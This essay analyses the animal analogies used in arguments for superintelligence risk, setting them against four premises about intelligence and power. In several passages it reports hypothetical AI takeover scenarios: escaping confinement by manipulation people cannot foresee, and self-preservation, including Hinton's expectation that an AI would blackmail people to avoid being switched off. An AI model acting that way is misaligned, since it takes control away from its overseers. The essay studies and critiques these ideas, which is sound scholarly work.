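# Analogies for superintelligence risk: grasshoppers, bumblebees and the difference between intelligence and power

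## What the comparisons claim and the argument they share

Writers who warn that artificial intelligence could end humanity often explain the danger by comparing people with a less intelligent animal. In a typical version, a grasshopper lives in a field where a company is about to build houses. The builders have nothing against the grasshopper, and most of them will never see it, but their digging will kill it. The grasshopper cannot change the building plan or understand it. These writers warn that people may one day be in the grasshopper's position relative to some AI system.

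An analogy like this compares a familiar case, the source (people and grasshoppers), with the case the speaker wants to draw a conclusion about, the target (AI and people). The inference is good if source and target are alike in the respects that bear on the conclusion. A difference that bears on the conclusion is a disanalogy. For instance, people would design the AI and choose where to run it, whereas grasshoppers did not design the builders. Defenders and critics of these comparisons disagree about how much that helps.

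The AI in these comparisons is usually a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership, includes social skill as well as scientific creativity, and leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious. The worry is decades older than his book. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who foresaw an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the result might be the physical extinction of the human race.

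Some definitions of superintelligence are more demanding than Bostrom's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, explained the term in 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. In the *Full Transcript* of the episode, he describes something that can beat any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. A machine could outthink every individual scientist and still not meet this definition, because eight billion people with universities and armies can do much that no one person can. The comparison with grasshoppers fits Yudkowsky's machine better than one that can only outthink individuals.

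Researchers do not agree that superintelligence exists yet, though a few writers now say it does. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a 2026 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, cites an AI model's disproof of an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture and says superintelligence is "certainly here". It adds that people still drive to work and collect their pay much as before. Either the post uses the word to mean something weaker than Bostrom did, or superior intelligence changes the world less than the comparisons suggest.

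Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses the wider notion of an existential threat, which also covers the irreversible decline of civilisation. Permanent loss of control, where people survive but no longer decide what happens to them, falls between the two. People in the industry have publicly backed these worries since at least May 2023, when some of the most influential figures in technology signed a letter about reducing the risk of extinction from AI (Campanella, 2024). Campanella compares AI to the arrival of an extraterrestrial civilisation.

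### Intelligence and power

People use "intelligence" in two senses in this debate, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Intelligence can mean cognitive skill, the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, regardless of what it achieves. Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* (2026) uses the word this way when it ranks bumblebees among the best thinkers despite their tiny brains, without implying that they hold any power. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes a stricter measure of the same kind. According to *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay critical of the animal comparisons, he equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how well a system picks up new abilities for a given amount of practice and prior knowledge.

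In the other sense, intelligence is success, the ability to achieve one's goals across many settings. An article in Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, defines it as the ability to acquire and use effective means to an end. Its examples are a cockroach that evades a broom and a species that decides to go to the moon "and then actually do[es] this". Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a similar definition from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* gives Bostrom's working definition as the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which falls somewhere between the two senses. Using the means to an end, unlike finding them, takes hands, money, allies or permission as well as thought.

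Power is the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including against resistance. If intelligence means success, it already includes some power, and the Motherboard author's statement that "intelligence confers power" is nearly true by definition. The hard question is then whether an AI could have that kind of intelligence. If intelligence means cognitive skill, an AI's superiority is much easier to establish (results on examinations and mathematics problems are evidence for it), but whether that skill would bring power is an empirical question. It is a mistake to show that an AI leads in cognitive skill and then assume it has the power that comes with success.

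### Incomprehension

The published grasshopper comparison has a narrower point than the one about the building site. It comes from a Motherboard article that defended Sam Harris's alarm about superintelligence soon after the neuroscientist gave a TED talk on the subject. The article uses the comparison to warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that are not human. Someone who assumes that a superintelligence would share our motives is like a grasshopper telling other grasshoppers that the great human passion is sitting on blades of grass.

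That grasshopper has misjudged what people want but has learned nothing about what they can do to it. A reader could accept this lesson and still expect a superintelligence to be harmless, since a mind with unfamiliar motives might have gentle ones. The article later argues that superintelligence is dangerous, but it uses a different animal to make that argument.

*AGI Analogies* (2018) presents incomprehension as a greater threat. Kesteloot posted it on his website that February because he had found it hard to feel the size of the problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) In his analogy, two cats agree to sit still whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer breaks the agreement in seconds, because the cats chase the dot. No cat would have thought of developing a laser to move another cat, and the cats do not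 experience it as an attack. Kesteloot expects an AI that wants to escape confinement to have an equivalent of the laser pointer. He writes that people imagine the AI bargaining with a cure for cancer, because a clever human prisoner would do that, and they prepare defences against clever human prisoners.

Kesteloot's other example is odder. Suppose you want a rich person to feed, house and protect your family. You would probably try argument or flattery, but cows got all of this from humans by being delicious. The example shows, as he intends, that influence can come by a route nobody thinks to guard. But the cows planned nothing. Their position is the result of human breeding and appetites, and they end up slaughtered. A less intelligent animal shaped the behaviour of a more intelligent one without using any intelligence, which is hard to square with the rest of his post.

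The laser pointer analogy also has a gap. The pointer works because people already know that cats chase moving dots and because a factory already makes pointers. Kesteloot supposes that humans have some equally reliable trigger, perhaps a long sequence of vowels, and that an AI could find it. He says he cannot name the method, since a method that people could think of would be the wrong sort of example. This difficulty is general, and it is why the computer scientist Conitzer also uses an analogy, in which ants try to align humans (give them aims that suit ants).

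### Indifference

Ezra Klein released a podcast interview with Yudkowsky on 15 October 2025 (Ezra's Bookshelf, *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?*, 2025), just after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the interview's most repeated line, Yudkowsky said that when people put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the line in his blog post *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he complains that Yudkowsky went straight to what superintelligent machines would do and never explained how anyone would build one.

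Yudkowsky uses the comparison with ants to argue that an AI needs no hostility to destroy people, only a project and no reason to spare them. Most people's picture of dangerous AI comes from films such as *The Terminator*, where the machines are malevolent. Malevolence seems a strange thing for an engineer to build by accident, and his argument does not require it.

Others had made the point long before. The Motherboard article uses the example of ants under a construction site and credits Harris with the same thought. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank, Eden (2016) uses an anthill in the path of a new motorway. Eden had spent years collecting scholarly essays for and against a "technological singularity", and reports that nearly all the careful ones reject the idea of a robot uprising and see the risk in a machine's indifference to humans.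 He adds that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to.

The pig and mink cases differ from the anthill more than Eden acknowledges. The ants die because nobody notices them, whereas the pigs and minks suffered because people wanted what their bodies could provide. Both kinds of case involve a lack of moral concern, but they suggest different things about AI. An AI that merely overlooks people might leave most of them alone, as builders leave most ants alone, while one that has a use for people would seek them out. Eden also suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior mind may be, but he gives no evidence beyond the animal examples.

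In 2023, Ryan Sean Adams, one of the Bankless hosts, asked Yudkowsky why people could not end up like ants, which we largely ignore unless they get into the cereal. Yudkowsky had already given most of his answer. He had said that the AI neither hates nor loves you, and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". The ant heap comparison does not include this claim about what the AI would use. Building a skyscraper destroys the ants on one plot. For the comparison to lead to extinction, Yudkowsky needs an AI that has some use for every plot and for whatever is standing on it.

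A bumblebee would work as well as an ant or a grasshopper in any of these sentences, though no prominent writer seems to have made the comparison in print. It is a useful check on the others because a bumblebee has respectable cognitive skill for its size but no more influence than an ant over where the skyscraper is built.

### Dependence

Comparisons with apes lead to a different fear. In a 2015 NPR interview, Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and that machines with more of it could be very powerful relative to us. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* quotes the interview and gives his example, that the fate of the gorillas depends on what humans do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no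 say in their future. Russell's problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. He uses it to argue for building AI differently, so that machines remain uncertain about what people want.

Stephen Hawking had made much the same comparison in 2015 without mentioning apes. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) reports his analogy that people now have the power to decide the fate of less intelligent beings, and computers might one day have that power over people. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a tentative post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the chimpanzee analogy common and cites Yudkowsky's use of it in December 2017, in a reply to Chollet's doubts about an intelligence explosion.

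The more intelligent party does not kill off the other in any of these comparisons. Gorillas survive on terms that people set, which most naturally suggests loss of control. An argument from gorillas to extinction needs a further premise about what people would choose to do with gorillas, or an AI with people.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows who are tired of building nests. They decide that an owl would be a great help and set out to find an owl's egg. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to the doubting sparrow and its followers. He uses the fable to argue that people should know how to control a superintelligence before they have one. It is weak as a comparison of intelligence,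 because an owl's size, beak and talons would make it dangerous to sparrows even if it were less intelligent than they are.

*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) has a similar mixture. Smith's pet rabbit bit his finger by accident, and he realized that a tiger in its place would have killed him. People keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves, and until now, he writes, nobody has had to apply that principle to intelligence. His tiger stands for AI, but a tiger could kill its owner even though it is less intelligent than he is.

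Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, prefers to ask people how many examples they know of a much smarter thing controlled by a much less smart one. When he asked Alex Kantrowitz this on the *Big Technology* podcast, Kantrowitz answered "Zero". *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* describes the exchange and Hinton's decision to give up research after leaving Google in 2023 so that he could warn people full time. His question is broader than the gorilla comparison because it covers every relation between unequal minds, including relations among people. This breadth makes the question more powerful if the answer really is zero, but it also leaves more room for counterexamples. Any example can be disputed, though, because "much smarter" is imprecise.

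### Defeat

Unlike the comparisons so far, in which the weaker party never gets to fight, another set from Yudkowsky has it fight and lose. In March 2023 he wrote an article for *Time* that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. It gave several ways to picture a conflict with a superhuman intelligence: a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs; the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first; and *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of humans with a much smaller brain, trying to fight *Homo sapiens*. He was arguing against the idea that an AI on a server would be a bookish thinker with no means of hurting anyone.

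Yudkowsky explains the chess case more fully on Bankless. He calls Stockfish "efficient" relative to you, meaning that its move may not be the best possible, but you will do worse if you pick another, and you cannot find a better one without consulting a stronger program. He concludes that you can be very confident Stockfish will win even though you cannot predict its moves, which looks paradoxical at first. If you could predict them, you would be at least as good at chess as Stockfish. He applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, and does not regard his inability to say how it would defeat humanity as an objection to the prediction that it would.

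This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed plot, but it has limits. Yudkowsky himself says that Stockfish plays on a very narrow board and that its superiority there does not extend to everything. Other limits follow from how chess works. Both players start with the same sixteen pieces, obey the same rules and see the whole position, so any difference in the result comes from skill. An AI would start with no resources of its own, against opponents who own the power stations. We also know that the two sides in chess want incompatible things, because the rules make them. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares handle this last point in their 2025 book. They raise the question of whether Stockfish "wants" to win and let the answer depend on how the reader defines the word, whereas the essay holds that whether an AI wants anything affects what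 one should predict about it.

The comparison between the eleventh century and the present raises a harder problem for the argument, though people rarely mention it. People in the eleventh century were born about as intelligent as people today. A modern army would beat a medieval one because it has aircraft, radio and explosives, which come from nine hundred years of accumulated knowledge and the factories that put it to use. The comparison illustrates very well how badly a fight can go for the side with older technology, but it doesn't support the claim that a difference in intelligence produces the technology.

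### The argument in four premises

Most of the people who use these comparisons are defending one argument. Set out in steps, it has four premises.

1. Gap: an AI could exceed humans in intelligence about as far as humans exceed these animals.
2. Cause: humans have power over the animals because humans are more intelligent.
3. Transfer: greater intelligence would give an AI similar power over people and over the physical world.
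4. Disregard: the AI would use that power with as little regard for people as people show for the animals.

The conclusion is that if someone builds such an AI, human extinction or permanent loss of control is likely.

The animals only provide a yardstick, so support for Gap has to come from what machines are and how they improve. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, argues that people have built bulldozers much stronger than themselves and aeroplanes much faster, and that there are good reasons to expect the same for general problem-solving. Newport complains that Yudkowsky took Gap for granted in the Klein interview.

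Cause is a claim only about the source of the analogy, so evidence about the past can settle it without any guess about AI. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, states it flatly. It says that lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, and that intelligence is the only advantage people have over them, yet people keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them close to extinction.

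The same text then acknowledges that a single human among lions, with no materials to build anything, would be torn to pieces. It replies that a superintelligence would be in a different position because it would have human civilisation around it, with people to persuade and computer networks to break into. The Motherboard author similarly describes a ghost in the hardware that could control any device within electronic reach. These are arguments for Transfer, and they are separate from the evidence about lions, because humans did not come to dominate lions through persuasion or by taking over infrastructure. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes the general complaint that someone has to say what the machine can accomplish and how those accomplishments become power over people who may oppose it.

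Cause and Transfer are therefore less closely connected than the comparisons suggest. Cause could be true and Transfer false if intelligence gave humans their power only in combination with hands, large numbers and a very long time. Transfer could also be true without Cause, since an AI might gain power by a route that no human ancestor took. Evidence that humans owe their position to something other than intelligence would remove the best reason from the animal comparisons for believing Transfer, but it wouldn't affect the other reasons.

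The comparisons divide the work unevenly.

| Comparison | What it supports | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper and the blade of grass | A small part of Disregard: an AI's motives may not resemble ours | Gap, Cause and Transfer |
| Cats and the laser pointer | Transfer, through influence that the victim does not recognise | Gap and Disregard; that people have a trigger like the cats' |
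| Ant heap and skyscraper | Disregard | Gap, Cause and Transfer; that the AI's projects would reach everywhere |
| Gorillas, chimpanzees and lions | Cause | Gap, Transfer and Disregard |
| Sparrows and the owl | None directly; control has to come before construction | That the owl will be dangerous |
| Hinton's question | Transfer, as far as it concerns authority over people | Gap and Disregard |
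| Novice and chess engine | Transfer, inside a contest with fixed rules and equal forces | Gap outside chess; that the two sides want incompatible things |
| Eleventh century and twenty-first | That better technology wins wars | Gap and Disregard; that intelligence would yield the technology |

Gap appears in the right-hand column in nearly every row. Support for Disregard comes almost entirely from the insect comparisons, while the ape comparisons give the most support to Cause and little to Disregard. The argument therefore needs both the ants and the gorillas, and a speaker who moves from one to the other in a few sentences can seem to have established more than either comparison does alone.

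The support the premises give the conclusion depends on how likely all four are to be true together. If a reader gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 70% each, it is about 24%. These figures are illustrative, and the product is closer to a lower bound on the probability of disaster than to an estimate, because disaster could also happen in a way that makes one of the premises false. But someone can consistently find every comparison fairly persuasive and still think disaster is less likely than not.

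### Instrumental convergence

Indifference alone need not lead to harm, so the argument also needs a reason to expect conflict. People care little about the bacteria on the sea floor, for example, and mostly do nothing to them. In the ant comparison, the conflict arises because the anthill happens to be on the building plot, which looks like bad luck. The usual reason for expecting AI and people to conflict by default is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find resources and self-preservation useful. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive of advanced AI systems, and Bostrom developed the idea in his book.

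An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the goal would then probably go unmet. It also has a reason to acquire energy and raw materials, because they help with most projects. The Motherboard article describes a hypothetical superintelligence that is instructed to harvest as much solar energy as possible, and that destroys the biosphere by covering all land with panels. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. On the building site, the company wants land for houses, but the grasshopper would also be in danger if a farmer or an airport operator wanted the land.

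Hinton argues that a reasoning AI will see that it cannot complete the tasks people give it if it no longer exists, so it will create the sub-goal of continuing to exist, even if nobody built in an instinct for survival. He expects it to resort to things like blackmail to achieve that sub-goal.

Pinker objects that goals are extraneous to intelligence, and asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals. But he argues that, because of instrumental convergence, the paperclip maker would take control even without wanting to rule anyone, since control is useful for making paperclips.

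The reasoning implies that an agent has a motive to take things, but not that nothing holds it back. People also want resources, and they are often restrained by caring about one another or by fear of the consequences. Yudkowsky addresses this gap with a separate claim, that nobody on earth has the technical knowledge to control in detail what an advanced AI ends up caring about. If he is wrong, an AI could want resources and still leave people their share.

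Eden also notes that Omohundro's argument covers only systems that improve themselves and pursue a measurable goal, under circumstances such as free-market competition. It would not cover a system that pursued no goal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio hopes to build such a system, called Scientist AI, which would make predictions and take no actions of its own. Hinton says this is one reason he is less gloomy than he was a year or two ago.

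## Whether an AI could exceed humans as humans exceed insects

The first premise, Gap, is that an AI could be more intelligent than people by a margin about as wide as the one between people and insects. Many critics accept that machines could be more intelligent than people and dispute only the size of the margin. Judging its size requires a way to put a grasshopper, a person and a machine on the same scale.

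### A formula for intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious proposal for such a scale. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn that into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and picks its next action.
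- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because no short program produces it.
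- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all the environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many simple environments and reasonably well in complex ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very badly. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that program would earn some reward in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

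Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires checking that no shorter program describes the environment, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests avoiding this difficulty with a different weighting that favours environments a computer can run quickly. Legg himself later wrote, with Veness in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), that the original measure is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

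The formula still supports Gap a little, because it shows that a single scale for insects, people and machines is at least coherent. The top score on that scale belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before each action. No one could build AIXI, because it depends on the same incomputable quantity. But the theory doesn't locate humans on the scale. They might be far below the best machine anyone could build or fairly near it, and that gap could be larger or smaller than the one between a bumblebee and a person.

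This definition also treats intelligence as success, so it already includes some power, though Legg and Hutter do distinguish intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but on that round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Intelligence in this sense makes success more likely across many situations but doesn't guarantee it in any particular one.

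### Whether human ability is a ceiling

The usual argument that intelligence could go well beyond the human level is that ours stopped where it did for accidental reasons. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* mentions that neurons fire slowly and that a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, neither of which limits a machine. People also built cities and sciences within a few thousand years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, which suggests that they are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence a civilisation requires than near the maximum physics allows.

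Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, doubts that an AI could exceed humans as humans exceed insects. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Perhaps we are, but the existence of a limit is no evidence that we have reached it. For example, nothing can go faster than light, but people still built vehicles that go much faster than a horse.

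The argument from accident is a persuasive case that intelligence greater than ours is possible. It is a much weaker guide to how much greater, since the size of the birth canal can explain why human brains stopped growing but not what larger brains would have achieved.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly's main objection is that there is no single scale of intelligence. In his view, intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and each species has its own mixture. He finds no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember the location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, and would rather call AI alien than superior.

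Kelly is right that the animals have no single ranking, and some of his main opponents agree.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that intelligence isn't one-dimensional and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, but denies that these complications will stop AI near the human level. A large gap in intelligence also doesn't require a single scale. If one mind is better than another at nearly every kind of thinking, it comes out ahead however those abilities are combined, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that. An advantage in one remaining ability, like the squirrel's memory, is of little use against someone who wants to cut down the tree.

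Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. He argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything should lose to specialised minds at each task. He compares AI with industrial machinery. After two hundred years, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. The comparison is somewhat weaker now that one language model can write essays, translate and program, jobs that needed separate software when he wrote. A set of specialised programs that call on one another could also have the breadth that he thinks a single program must lack.

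Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, says in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that the word "intelligence" covers two abilities, learning and doing. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but be unable to learn anything new. People normally have both abilities, but AI developers usually train a system before deploying it, and they can control what it learns. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent AI can be a pool of resources that people apply to tasks, rather than a single entity with its own plans.

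Legg and Hutter also discuss the child and the adult, but they see the difference as one of time scale. Their formula adds up reward over an agent's whole existence, so quick learning and ready skill both raise the same score. That is convenient for ranking agents, but it hides the distinction between learning and skill that Drexler cares about. If he is right, Gap could be true of AI as a whole even if there were no powerful agent, only very good tools. He concedes that powerful agents are possible and would challenge security, but argues that they add surprisingly little value over other ways of organising AI. Companies are investing heavily in agents anyway, so his argument is better evidence that people could choose the alternatives than that they will.

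### Deutsch's threshold

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, accepts that humans far exceed other animals but denies that anything could exceed humans by as much. He thinks people crossed a threshold when they became able to create explanations, and that every explanation is now within their reach.

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory. People can extend both, since they can use the faster computers they build to think faster. If a mind were to us as we are to ants, he says, part of the difference would be hardware, which people could make up by adding more. The rest would have to be concepts that humans are inherently unable to grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees believes there may be some, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand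 quantum theory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that supposing a realm only superhumans can explain is tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural.

Commenters on that post were not convinced. One pointed out that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could work out a huge mathematical function by hand without understanding the result. Another said that in kindergarten he could have learned each step of Boolean logic with no idea what the steps were for. Another problem is that the evidence for Deutsch's view comes from things people have managed to understand, and we could hardly list a concept that was beyond us.

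Even if Deutsch is right, an AI could still think faster than people, and speed may be enough. If an AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a day of its planning would take that person more than two and a half years to think through. Being able to understand a plan eventually doesn't help if the AI carries it out first. Deutsch's remedy, extra hardware for human brains, has the same weakness, because people would need to develop and install it while the AI was already using the faster computers. Kelly, arguing against a different opponent, likewise says that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time, which in practice can be a matter of life and death. This argument from speed assumes that the plan depends mostly on thinking. Experiments and construction take time no matter who plans them, and a slow plan gives people a chance to catch up.

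Deutsch's view therefore weakens some of the comparisons more than others. A grasshopper could never understand a building plan, but if Deutsch is right, no human is in that position. His view doesn't affect the comparisons in which the weaker side fights and loses, because a side can lose to moves it is able to understand, as when a beaten chess player follows every winning move afterwards, which is often possible.

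### Counting neurons

Human and insect brains can be compared by their number of neurons. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that an adult human brain has about 86 billion. Common estimates are around a million for bees and perhaps 400,000 for locusts, which are a kind of grasshopper, though the locust figure is rougher. By these estimates, a person has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a bumblebee and about 215,000 times as many as a locust.

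The ratios show that nervous systems can differ in size by a factor of a hundred thousand, and that evolution got from one end of that range to the other. They don't show that a person is 86,000 times as intelligent as a bumblebee, a claim with no clear meaning. How neurons are arranged evidently matters a great deal. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement.

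The ratio is also hard to apply to machines. The units in an artificial neural network are much simpler than living neurons, so comparing their number with a brain's neuron count establishes little. A town of 86,000 people has 86,000 times as many neurons as one resident, which is about the ratio between a human and a bumblebee. The town can do a great deal that no resident could do alone, but the gap in ability is not like that between a person and an insect. Part of the reason must be that people exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. Copies of an AI might exchange them much faster, but how much that would add is unknown.

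### What more intelligence cannot buy

In some tasks, even a very large advantage in intelligence doesn't help. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson distinguish tasks that people already do almost perfectly from tasks that are too hard for anyone to do well. Noughts and crosses is the first kind. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old.

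Their main example of an impossibly hard task is long-range prediction in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual climate of the place. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case: a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. If two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they strike the curved edge at slightly different angles, leave in slightly different directions, and drift further apart on the way to the next disk. With disks of radius $R$ at a distance $L$ from one another, an initial error $d_0$ grows after $N$ bounces to at least

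$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^{N} d_0$$

Heninger takes a radius of 2 cm and a distance of 5 cm, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Quantum mechanics rules out an initial error much smaller than the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, which makes it at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

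The same formula shows that extra precision adds little to the forecast. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, would extend the forecast only to about twelve bounces.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same argument would rule out human planning, yet people live among chaotic systems and make plans that work. The post argues that chaos would protect us only if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and that there is no reason to think they have. Chaos can also be controlled. Fast vibration, for example, will hold upright a double pendulum, which is a standard example of a chaotic system. Heninger's own account of expert pinball supports the reply. Good players keep the ball away from the disks by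 catching it on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them.

Computational complexity sets another kind of limit. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need around 140,000 years. Raye argues in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that if P≠NP, problems of this kind are hard for every possible reasoner. P≠NP is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick general method of solution. However, it concerns exact answers and the worst cases. By 2006, mathematicians had found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, using methods that avoid checking most routes, and a nearly shortest route is good enough for most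 purposes.

These limits also apply to humans, which matters because Gap is about a relative advantage. Nobody has solved chess, and a perfect player may never exist. But the best chess programs are now rated above 3,600 on computer rating lists, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Programs and humans are rated in separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but taken at face value, the difference implies that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI could not forecast next month's weather, but it would still be far ahead of us.

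The evidence therefore supports large advantages for AI in some tasks and none in others. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far below the best possible performance on many important skills. Persuasion and engineering are important skills, unlike noughts and crosses, and nobody has proved where their limits lie.

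### Options the ants cannot conceive

The insect comparisons are unsettling because the stronger party has options the weaker one cannot imagine, which ratings and neuron counts don't capture. Nobody can give a direct example of an option humans cannot imagine, as Kesteloot found with his laser pointer, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* puts humans in the stronger position, in a series of imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow managed to align with ant interests.

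In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. They never develop science, so when a disease arrives they cannot save the ants. In the second, the humans have more freedom and are built to enjoy killing anteaters. They set up enormous anteater farms, release the anteaters next to the colonies and spear them, usually before they can eat the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and they could not have understood an anteater farm even if someone had explained it afterwards.

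Other memoirs describe attempts to close the loophole. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where food is, but cannot explain infection. Humans who are limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the nest, but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In a later memoir, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that a few ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

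The ants have to write their instructions in ant concepts. Instructions narrow enough to rule out the farms also rule out medicine, and looser ones allow the farms. Conitzer contrasts this with familiar stories such as the paperclip maker, in which people can see exactly what they should have forbidden. If an AI were as far above us as we are above ants, we might never know what had gone wrong.

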